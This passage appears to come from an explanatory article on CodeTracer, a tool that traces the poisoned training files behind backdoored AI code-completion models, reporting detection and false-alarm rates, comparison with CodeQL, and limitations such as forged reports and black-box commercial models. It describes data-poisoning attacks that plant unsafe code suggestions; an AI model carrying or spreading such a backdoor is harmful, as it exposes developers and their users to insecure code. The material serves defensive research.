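Only the best match counts, so an attacker can't easily hide a harmful function by surrounding it with harmless ones. The language model then compares the 500 highest-scoring files with its description and decides which contain the same unsafe behaviour.

The main tests of CodeTracer covered eight attacks and three vulnerabilities. Each dataset had 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones (140 for TrojanPuzzle). CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones. A search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. The attacks succeeded on 17% to 89% of test prompts before the researchers removed the traced files, and on at most 3% afterwards.

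Ordinary screening did much worse. For one of the vulnerabilities, the code scanner CodeQL missed 47% to 100% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack.

If CodeTracer finds all 20 poisoned files and wrongly flags 72 of the 80,000 clean ones, only 22% of the files it flags are poisoned. Deleting 72 clean files does the dataset little harm, but a developer who used the list to accuse people would mostly accuse the wrong ones.

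Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* raises a related concern about the low number of false alarms. All three vulnerabilities are common in ordinary code, so the result is impressive only if the clean files included enough examples of them that no attacker had planted.

CodeTracer also assumes that the model was clean before fine-tuning and that the report of a bad suggestion is genuine. An attacker could invent a bad suggestion to get somebody else's code removed, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person check reports first. The largest test had 8 million clean files, far fewer than a big pretraining set.

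Getting a report at all may be the bigger difficulty, because Oh and colleagues found that programmers often accept poisoned suggestions. A company that uses a commercial model over the internet can't investigate much further, because it has neither the model parameters that Microsoft's scanner needs nor the training data that CodeTracer needs. It can report the suggestion to the model's developer and hope that the developer looks into it.
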